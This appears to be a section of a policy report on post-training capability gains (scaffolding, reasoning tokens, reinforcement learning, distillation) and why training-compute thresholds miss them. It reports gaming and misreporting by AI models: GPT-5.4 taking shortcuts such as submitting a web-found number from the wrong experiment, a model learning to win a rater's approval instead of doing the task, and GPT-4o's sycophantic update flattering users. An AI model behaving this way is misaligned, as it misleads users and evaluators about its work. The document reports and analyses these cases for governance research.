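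Each of the last two figures had a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and the 8-point difference between them was not statistically significant. OpenAI's training had added about 26 points, roughly as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 used ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5. If the success rate rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, the compute-equivalent gain of METR's 8-point improvement was only about 10^(8/26), or 2.

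That conversion is rough, and METR expected substantial room for improvement. It had tried a limited set of techniques, could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service, and did not focus on dangerous tasks, for which OpenAI may have done less training. But METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the untrained version, which probably made OpenAI's contribution look too large. Two publicly available scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic agent with the same model, so a poor scaffold could evidently lower a tester's results more than a good one would raise them.

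### Newer models under different scaffolding

Huang and Yang (2025) later reported larger gains in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, which tested three models on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. In an earlier evaluation that let each model choose the best of its 32 attempts per problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. Huang and Yang had each model write a proof, improve it, then repeatedly list and correct its errors. They accepted a proof only if it passed five checks. With this procedure and no tools, each model solved five of the six problems.

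Extra tokens account for some of the improvement. Gemini 2.5 Pro could spend at most 32,768 tokens reasoning about one request, which is too few for a typical Olympiad problem, but each new request reset the limit. However, the earlier evaluation also used a lot of compute, and its 32 attempts did not build on one another.

Results on practical computer work can depend on how well the scaffold suits the model. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce results from published research by running the original code. The table shows the share of 39 tasks that each combination of model and scaffold completed, though reasoning settings differed between some combinations.

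| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 82.1% | 100% | 51.3% |
| OpenCode | 82.1% | 82.1% | 84.6% |
| Developer's own (Claude Code or Codex) | 89.7% | 92.3% | 94.9% |

CORE-Agent was the best scaffold for Opus 4.6 and by far the worst for GPT-5.4. Part of the reason is that GPT-5.4 read answers off images of charts in 56% of its runs with CORE-Agent, compared with 1% with Codex, often after giving up on the original code. Such attempts succeeded only about half the time. In one task, broken links had left the input data folder empty. GPT-5.4 with CORE-Agent searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment, whereas with Codex it ran the code, traced a crash to an overlong file path and fixed the problem.

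Scaffolds also affected older models' results on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found a median spread of 15.6 percentage points between the best and worst scaffold for the same model. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which appeared with nine scaffolds, the spread was 29.8 points. Scaffold design explains only part of these differences, since repeated entries with the same model and a scaffold of the same name differed by a median of 5.4 points.

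Such differences make it hard to attribute a score to a model. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how well rankings on 22 benchmarks would hold up under new test conditions, on a scale where 1 means perfectly. Rankings of complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the models alone scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Adding even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised those figures by less than 0.1; only testing with more scaffolds would fix the problem.

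The choice between competent scaffolds can make little difference to a model's results. In February 2026 METR compared its general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models. It found no significant difference in the length of task that Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 could complete. *AgencyBench* (2026) found a 20.5% improvement when Opus 4.5 used Anthropic's scaffold instead of a general one, but tested only ten scenarios. METR's comparison is the stronger evidence, though Claude Code and Codex may do better in their usual setting, where a person checks the work along the way.

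### Whether the gains shrink as models improve

Newer models do make some parts of a scaffold unnecessary. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early when it neared the limit of its context window, so engineers had the scaffold clear the window and pass a summary to a fresh copy of the model. Opus 4.5 mostly stopped finishing early, so the engineer who built the game maker left this step out. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also stopped dividing the work into short stages, and the separate checker was useful only on the hardest parts. The engineer thinks useful scaffolding moves to harder tasks as models improve.

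In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted that the choice of scaffold would matter less for the strongest models. The experiment ran five models in three scaffolds on questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, and the results did not support the prediction. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points, more than it changed the scores of the smaller Claude models. GPT-5.5's score changed by only 6 points. The 28-point figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and falls to 14 if those runs count as failures. The differences may be smaller in normal use, because the simplest scaffold had different tools from the other two and Starace switched reasoning off for every model.

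*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of agents in 260 configurations, giving both the same amount of compute. The best team scored 80.8% higher than a single agent in financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts. The worst scored 70.0% lower than a single agent in a planning game where each step depends on the one before. Agents in a team have to share the token budget, and they lose information when they summarise their work for one another. When a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents tended to lower the score.

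*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) found that a single agent did better than a team of agents in customer service at every level of model ability tested with the same simulated user. However, the team was at a disadvantage because its planning agent could not see the tool descriptions.

The 45% figure is not a general limit. R&D World (2026) lists Anthropic's results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Using a team of agents raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 84.3% to 88.5%, and the stronger Claude Mythos 5's from 88.0% to 93.3%. This removed about 27% of Opus 4.8's errors and 44% of Mythos 5's. Web research is easy to divide, and agents working in parallel can use more tokens in total than Kim and colleagues allowed.

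The evidence shows no steady trend in either direction. Newer models need less help with planning and staying on task, which may be why METR found so little difference between good scaffolds. But a bad scaffold can still hide much of what a strong model can do, as GPT-6 Astra's results on the puzzle games show.

### Gains from outside the developer

Scaffolding usually runs on the customer's computers, so the developer's servers handle only the requests and the model's replies, and the developer may never learn how well the whole system performs. If the weights can be downloaded, the developer may not even receive the requests. Huang and Yang's method consists of prompts and a loop, so they needed no cooperation from Google, xAI or OpenAI, and they published the code.

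Companies also build systems around existing models. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported that a system built by Poetiq, an outside firm, around Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 54% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark in the series, at $30 per task. The best commercial model without such a system, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task.

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports an even larger difference. The makers of this open-source toolkit gave Claude Opus 5 a command line, file tools and a written log of each game, and it scored 99.95%, against an official score of 30.16%. The scores are not strictly comparable, because the higher one comes from 25 games, apparently the public ones. The model wrote 734 small programs to analyse the games, which the official scaffolding would not have allowed.

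### When the first test was weak

Opus 5's later result is little evidence of progress in scaffolding, because command lines and log files already existed when it got its official score. GPT-5.6 Sol is an even clearer case, because OpenAI already used both memory settings in ChatGPT and Codex, so the official test showed less than those products could do. ARC Prize had a good reason to use plain scaffolding: it wanted to compare all models under the same conditions. But a test designed for fair comparison can badly underestimate what a model can do, as with AISI's lower token limit.

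Higher scores can also come from changes to the test or from scaffolding that engineers have tuned to its tasks. Nadgir and colleagues found 15 errors in the original version of their benchmark, including wrong answers in the answer key and tasks that no agent could solve. Correcting such errors raises scores even if the model and its scaffold stay the same. They also found 20 tasks with shortcuts, which had made some agents look better than they were.

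Testing with several scaffolds gives a better idea of what a model can do. In the study by Nadgir and colleagues, Opus 4.5 completed 32 of the 39 tasks with each of two scaffolds, CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the results differed on 12 tasks. With each scaffold, the model must therefore have completed six tasks that it failed with the other, so it completed 38 with at least one of them. A tester using only one scaffold would have reported 82%, while a user who tried both and could recognise a correct result would have reached 97%.

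## How further training of an existing model raises capability

Further training improves a model's weights, so every user gets the benefit, even in a single short attempt, whereas extra tokens and better scaffolding help only the users who pay for them or build them. Since OpenAI's o1, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has produced many of the largest gains from further training.

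### Learning from scored attempts

The Chinese company DeepSeek used this training to build R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, from the same pre-trained base as its earlier model V3. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training in unusual detail.

The researchers started with the base version of V3, which had only been pre-trained, and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic. In each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, and a program scored every attempt for a correct final answer and the required layout. The score did not depend on how the model reasoned.

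The training software then compared each attempt with the others at the same question:

A = (r − mean of the 16 scores) / (standard deviation of the 16 scores)

Here r is the attempt's score and A is its advantage. Suppose four attempts are right and score 1, while twelve are wrong and score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The software adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, and it limits how much the model can change in one step.

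If all 16 attempts fail, they get the same score, and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has only about a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. The method therefore works best on problems that the model already solves occasionally.

The model's success rate on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. Its answers also became much longer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a fuller version of the paper, reports that words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. Part of the gain therefore came from the model learning to use more inference compute.

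This first model, R1-Zero, mixed languages and was hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on a small set of readable examples, then alternated between reinforcement learning and more fine-tuning. After the first fine-tuning, the model solved 59.0% of the AIME problems, far fewer than R1-Zero, although it followed formatting instructions much better. The finished R1 solved 79.8%. A tester who had only the early checkpoint would have underestimated the final model's score by about 21 percentage points.

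### What R1 gained and what it cost

The table compares R1 with the V3 that DeepSeek had released a month earlier.

| Benchmark | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2% | 65.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9% | 30.1% |

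The gains were largest in competition mathematics and programming. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests take a long time to run, and the model improved much less there. The comparison also understates what this kind of training achieved, because DeepSeek had already used outputs from the R1 series in V3's own post-training (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024).

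Training V3 took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. R1's additional training, including the work on R1-Zero, took 147,000 hours and cost $294,000:

147,000 / 2,788,000 ≈ 5.3%

The two main reinforcement learning runs lasted about 198 and 80 hours on 512 chips, less than 12 days in total, not counting earlier experiments. On its own, SecureBio's examination of GPT-6.2 Astra took longer than both runs combined.

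V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula for training compute gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the European threshold, and adding another 5% barely changes the total. A regulator who looked only at training compute would have no reason to treat R1 differently from V3, even though R1 solved twice as many of the competition problems.

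### Several releases from one base model

According to DeepSeek's release notes, its two updates in spring 2025 used the same base model and changed only the post-training. DeepSeek had therefore released four models from one pre-training run in about five months.

| Release | Date | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 39.2% | 59.1% |
| R1 | January 2025 | 79.8% | 71.5% |
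| V3-0324 | March 2025 | 59.4% | 68.4% |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | 91.4% | 81.0% |

V3-0324 updated the ordinary chat model, so it is best compared with V3 rather than R1. On a newer edition of the AIME, R1-0528 used almost twice as many tokens per problem as the first R1, so some of its improvement also came from longer reasoning.

Other developers have also produced updates quickly. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, released its open model Olmo 3 in November 2025. Its post-training took about nine days, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). The institute then continued the reinforcement learning for another three weeks and released the result in December as Olmo 3.1 Think. It reported gains of more than 5 points on AIME and more than 20 on an instruction-following test. Reinforcement learning for M1, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, also took three weeks, using 512 chips at a cost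 of about $530,000, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026).

The leading American companies disclose less. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year since its launch, each with new post-training. Customers saw the same name throughout. New names also appear often. Epoch AI's list of models that set a record on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, includes GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026 and GPT-5.4 Pro four weeks later. Readers cannot tell from the dates which of these share a base model.

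*dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, examines a METR chart that included unnamed Anthropic models, two of which had the same dates as public ones. It infers that each pair came from a single pre-trained model. The scores within a pair differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. The inference is a guess from a chart, but if it is right, two checkpoints of one model can differ by as much as some successive releases do.

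### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

A model whose score rises from 40% to 80% on a benchmark may have learned to solve new problems, or it may now reliably solve problems it used to solve only occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving base models and their reinforcement-trained versions the same problems and counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts was right.

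The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made good solutions more frequent but had not introduced new kinds of reasoning. After training, the models could also no longer find some solutions that the base models could.

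Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, since a model that makes many attempts at a numerical answer will sometimes get it right by chance. The researchers therefore read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. On a school mathematics benchmark, the base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also found the pattern in programming, where an incorrect program is unlikely to pass all its tests by chance.

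Two replies from 2025 dispute the conclusion. Wen and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on recent competition problems, even with many attempts. Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, in *ProRL*, trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some tasks that the base model failed on every attempt. The gains were greatest where the base model was weak.

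These results are compatible if a short run on familiar mathematics mainly improves reliability, while longer training on unfamiliar tasks can teach a model something new. All of these studies used models much smaller than today's best. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison on the leading commercial models, which concern regulators most, because it requires base weights that the large American developers do not release.

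OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), leans towards the view that abilities come from pre-training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes the other methods as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, similarly writes that pre-training gives the model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. Neither supports this view with an experiment like Yue and colleagues'.

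If further training only makes a model more reliable, someone testing it before an update can run each task hundreds of times and treat any success as something a later version may do routinely. Yue and colleagues' results suggest sampling the base model as well, because post-training may have hidden abilities that a different round of training could bring back. If training adds abilities, the tester can find them only by testing the new weights.

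Even if further training only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, it can greatly raise the success rate on long tasks. Suppose a hacking task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. It completes the task in about 1% of attempts (0.8^20). If an update raises the figure for each step to 98%, the model completes the task 67% of the time without having learned any new step. If the starting figure is 50% per step, the model completes the task about once in a million attempts, which is more than any tester could run. Testing the steps separately would give a better warning of such gains.

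Training a model on another model's outputs, called distillation, can go further, so an old model can improve because someone else has released a better one. Yue and colleagues found that distillation did give models new ways of reasoning, which they learned from a stronger model. DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-weight base model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning and 72.6% after fine-tuning on R1's outputs.

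### One score for thousands of tokens

Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) explains why reinforcement learning needs so much compute. In pre-training, the model gets a correction for every token it predicts. In reinforcement learning, it may write tens of thousands of tokens (up to 65,536 per attempt for R1-Zero late in its training) and then get a single score, which does not show which steps were good. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning yields between a thousand and a million times less information than pre-training for the same compute, and that the problem gets worse as tasks get longer.

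In another 2025 essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's charts for o1 to estimate that reinforcement learning compute had to grow about 10,000-fold to improve scores as much as a 100-fold increase in inference compute. R1's large gains from little training are consistent with this estimate. Reinforcement learning may have provided little information, but the base model already had most of the necessary knowledge, and a little training was enough to change how the model used it.

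The early gains also took little extra compute, because developers started with little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 5% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises total compute by only 43%. Once the two are equal, as reportedly happened with Grok 4, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that this catch-up could be a one-time effect that moves the longer trend forward by less than a year. Updates that use little compute may therefore bring smaller gains, though a developer with a new base model can start again from a low level of reinforcement learning.

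### Iterated distillation

A developer can also use inference compute to produce training material. The model first works on a problem with far more compute than usual, for example by searching or making many attempts. The developer then trains it to give the resulting answer directly. With the same extra compute, the improved model produces even better answers, which the developer uses for another round of training. This process is called iterated distillation. If it works, gains that would otherwise require extra compute on every task become a permanent part of the weights.

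AlphaGo Zero learned Go in this way, as DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2017. It started from random play. During training, it ran a search of 1,600 simulations for each move, which usually found a better move than the network's first choice. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves that the search selected and the eventual winner, and the improved network made later searches better. After 40 days and 29 million games, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 had a similar rating, 3,144, but used search.

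Language models have also improved slightly after training on model-generated solutions. Guo and colleagues had a partly trained version of R1 make several attempts at each problem, kept the correct solutions, and used about 600,000 of them to fine-tune the base model again. Scores rose from 74.0% to 78.1% on AIME 2024 and from 70.7% to 71.2% on GPQA Diamond. The new data also included about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, so the model's own solutions may not account for all of the gains.

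Iterated distillation can continue only while extra compute still produces better answers than the model gives directly. Search still made the final AlphaGo Zero much stronger, so the network still had much to learn from it. For R1-Zero, taking the most common of several answers raised the AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%, a useful but much smaller gain. The most common answer may also be wrong, and training on it would make that mistake more frequent. Ord suggests that iterated distillation in language models could speed up progress inside companies, but does not present it as already shown to work over many rounds. It is most plausible in mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a set of tests can take the place of the rules of Go.

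### OpenAI's pre-training record

Ord's 2025 analysis of AI governance starts from a shift in which companies relied less on larger pre-training runs and more on inference compute. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published data that allow a check of this premise for one company. Pachocki's post gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models, a measure of how badly they predict text they have not seen, in this case code from the company itself:

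log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower value is better. Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, puts GPT-4 at about 0.91, or a typical probability of 40% for the right token. OpenAI's models were producing a run of pioneering results in mathematics at about 0.76, or 47%.

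The record supports Ord's premise up to the end of 2025. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar log-perplexity despite being almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

Pre-training progress sped up in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the 13 published models for METR. On their fit, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, it fell further between February and November than in the preceding three years. The view that progress has moved away from pre-training described OpenAI well in 2025 but is now out of date.

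The reason the fall sped up is less clear. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once, in which case the pace may not last. Ord suspects that the measurement may have produced the curve's shape. OpenAI acknowledges that the set of test code was small, and newer models may also have trained on more code. Anthropic's own curve, published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), offers a partial check and also falls over time.

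Post-training still appears to matter. Kaplan notes that a base model's log-perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a developer could improve a model for months without changing this measure. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that, among reasoning models with downloadable weights whose base models predicted text equally well, scores on Epoch AI's index still rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). This suggests that improvements outside pre-training have accounted for about half the total pace of progress. However, the comparison is between different models, so it does not measure what one model gains from updates, and Ivanov, who made the estimate, is unsure whether it applies to the leading closed models.

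The effect of reinforcement learning is hard to isolate even within that half. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up when developers began using more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more inference compute, all within a few months. One of its four measures, from a benchmark that allows only five code submissions and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Recent reinforcement learning was not designed for those conditions. In a late 2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous writer observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. The writer suggests that Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. That would fit the timing, but so would other explanations, such as help from coding agents.

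Better pre-training produces a new base model rather than improving one already on the market. A developer planning a pre-training run knows in advance that the new model will need its own assessment. Older models can still benefit indirectly, through distillation from the new one.

### Updates that make a model worse

Further training can also lower scores. R1 did slightly worse than V3 at following formatting instructions (83.3% against 86.1%) and on obscure factual questions in Chinese (63.7% against 68.0%). The drop was larger on HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. Without DeepSeek's external filter, V3 scored 67.0% and R1 35.0%. DeepSeek attributes R1's poor result mainly to questions about copyright, such as requests for song lyrics. With the filter, V3 scored 96.0% and R1 89.3%. An update can therefore make earlier safeguard results outdated, as well as earlier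 capability results.

Training is most likely to go wrong when no program can check the answer and a second model has to judge it. The first model can then learn to get high ratings instead of doing the task well. For example, when DeepSeek used a model that rated helpfulness, the ratings went up while performance in programming contests went down. In the final stage of R1's training, DeepSeek therefore used such ratings only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

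OpenAI had a related problem with GPT-4o when an update it released on 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It said that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but that together they had weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

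OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the other results were good. It later said it would treat such behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the measurements looked good.

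## Why rules tied to one training run miss later gains

Regulators who use a training-compute threshold usually learn a model's training compute once, around the time of the main run. The gains from extra tokens, better scaffolding and further training mostly come later. The threshold can miss these gains in four ways, and fixing one may not fix the others.

### Four failures

A model below the training-compute threshold may come to match models above it. It still wouldn't need an assessment, although a rival with the same abilities and a training run above the threshold would. Ord gives the example of a 10^24 model that performs like a 10^27 one.

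An assessment can also become outdated. Even if the law covered a model from the start and the developer tested it properly, the model can later become more capable than the tests showed. The compute figure for the original training run stays the same, so it doesn't reflect the change.

It is often unclear whether an update is a new model. A law that requires one assessment per model needs a way to decide this, and names do not help much. DeepSeek gave two names to four releases from one pre-training run, while OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o under a single name.

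Finally, laws based on training compute place the duty to assess a model on the company that trained it. If another company later makes the model more capable, that company may have no such duty, and the original developer may not know about the gain.

### Four test cases

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the American threshold and twenty times the European one, and assesses it before release. One of the following changes then makes the model more capable.

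| Case | What happens | Total training compute afterwards | Failures it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The developer offers ten times the token budget | 2.0 × 10^26 | Outdated assessment |
| B | The developer adds a reinforcement learning update of 10^25 FLOP, or 5% | 2.1 × 10^26 | Outdated assessment, unclear whether it is a new model |
| C | An outside firm builds better scaffolding | 2.0 × 10^26 | Outdated assessment, missing duty |
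| D | An outside firm fine-tunes the model with 10^25 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^26, if someone adds the two firms' compute together | Outdated assessment, unclear whether it is a new model, missing duty |

The model in these cases starts above both thresholds, so the rules don't miss it, but they could miss a smaller one. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, for example, would be below the American threshold. On suitable tasks, using ten times the tokens may have the same effect as 3 to 10 times the training compute, so in case A the smaller model could perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

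The compute totals are a poor guide to how much each change matters. Case A adds no training compute, but its tenfold token budget would improve performance as much as a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning if the ratio Ord reports in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* holds here. Case B adds 5%, about the share DeepSeek used to turn V3 into R1, which doubled the model's score in competition mathematics. The 10^25 FLOP in case D would by itself equal the European threshold for a whole model and would cost an outside firm about $7 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices.

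### Methods that save training compute

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four development methods that weaken the link between training compute and capability. Developers have good reasons to use all four, whether or not they intend to avoid a law. When Pistillo and Villalobos wrote the paper, no known model had passed 10^26 FLOP, and the main American rule was Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

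Their first method is fine-tuning, which in their view mostly adjusts abilities that the model already has. Pistillo and Villalobos wanted to know how much of it would be enough to add general ability. They took a scaling law from a 2022 DeepMind study, in which a model's prediction error falls with training compute raised to the power 0.15. Errors in that study varied by about 1% by chance, so only a fall of about 2% would be a reliable sign of improvement. The compute needed for such a fall is:

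0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is 14.4% more than before, which they rounded up to 15%. But the scaling law describes pre-training, where extra compute slightly improves prediction on all kinds of text. Reinforcement learning concentrates on particular skills, and R1 gained a great deal from 5%. Pistillo and Villalobos note an exception in a footnote, a fine-tuning method that drastically improved results on practical tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. An update below 15% can therefore greatly improve a dangerous skill.

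A developer can also use an existing model to train another, as in distillation. "Kickstarting" applies the same idea to reinforcement learning agents, and the student may end up better than its teacher. In one experiment, a kickstarted agent matched an agent trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps. With "reincarnation", developers start reinforcement learning from a previously trained agent. This cut the compute needed to match the old agent by a factor of 10 to 15, and the compute needed to surpass it by a factor of 2 to 5. Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving at up to about tenfold for all three methods. Results for language models vary widely around that figure. In one comparison, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute (a factor of 2.5), while another model needed only a fiftieth of its teacher's compute.

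Model expansion adds new, untrained weights to a small trained model to make it larger. The enlarged model learns faster than one of the same size trained from scratch, and the savings in the collected studies range from 20% to 76%. The last method is to use more inference compute, and the estimate for it comes from Villalobos and Atkinson (2023).

| Method | Equivalent increase in training compute |
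|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | No general figure; a reliable general gain takes about 14% extra compute |
| Reusing a model | Up to about 10 times |
| Model expansion | 1.25 to about 4 times |
| 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute | About 100 times |
| 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more inference compute, in mathematics and programming | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

Inference compute has the largest estimated gains, and it is the only one of the four methods that adds nothing to the training total. These gains are also the hardest to reach in practice because they make every use of the model more expensive, which Pistillo and Villalobos think may make the method unattractive to developers. That argument is stronger for a chat service with millions of users than for someone with one valuable target. The estimates for the other methods are rough too, since they come from experiments that researchers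 designed for different purposes.

Reuse and expansion matter mainly because rules based on training compute can miss models that use them. If these methods cut the compute needed tenfold, a model trained at the European threshold could match one trained at the American threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos still want to keep the thresholds, but adjust them to account for such reductions.

### Hooker's criticism

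In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) doubts that training compute is a sound basis for such rules. She calls existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Part of her case is that small models keep overtaking large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion weights, easily beats BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best daily scores among models with up to 13 billion weights averaged about 39% at first and about 77% two years later. Better data, fine-tuning, distillation and tools all contributed, and most of these add little to the total training compute.

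This evidence is weaker than it looks. Training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of weights, so a small model trained on enough text can use as much compute as a large one. Aya is also newer than BLOOM, so comparing them shows that a fixed threshold goes out of date as methods improve. More training compute could still mean more capability among models from the same period.

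Hooker's doubts about prediction are harder to answer. Scaling laws forecast how well a model will predict text, but lawmakers need to know at what scale a model becomes dangerous. Programming ability has grown fairly predictably with compute, but many other abilities have not, and researchers often fit their curves to fewer than 100 models. Hooker found no policy that justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over another number. Executive Order 14110 also set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. One such model soon used six times that much compute but did not appear much riskier than its predecessors.

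Her remaining objections are about what the total leaves out. Two models trained with the same number of FLOP are treated as equally risky even if only one has had safety training. A product may combine several models, none of them powerful alone, and the policies she reviewed did not specify whether to add up their compute. They also did not cover models that one developer releases partway through training and another continues to train. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* adds that pre-training and training for reasoning turn compute into capability at different rates. The 10^25 FLOP in case B could therefore add much more or much less capability than the same amount of extra pre-training.

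Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with ones that change as the industry changes, and would base them on several measures, possibly including compute.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay lacks nuance about what thresholds should do. They compare their initial filter to the first step in a US environmental risk assessment, where officials check whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level and do a thorough study only if it does. On this view, 10^25 FLOP need not be the point at which models become dangerous.

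For a filter of this kind, missing a dangerous model is more serious than catching a harmless one, which the examination will clear. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators set the threshold about one order of magnitude lower to allow for future improvements after pre-training. They doubt that such improvements will let a model "leapfrog" others with orders of magnitude more pre-training, since larger models also benefit from them and sometimes gain more.

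Later results partly support this. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models scored higher than the smaller at every reasoning setting, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the network that both Astra models broke into. A tenfold margin would also cover most of the savings from reuse and expansion, but not a hundredfold gain from inference compute, which is most plausible in areas such as programming and hacking.

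Heim and Koessler also recommend counting only pre-training towards the threshold, because scaling laws describe pre-training, fine-tuning uses little compute, and developers could not practically re-measure every fine-tuned version. The second reason is much weaker now that some developers reportedly use as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. The third still applies. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, one website alone listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024.

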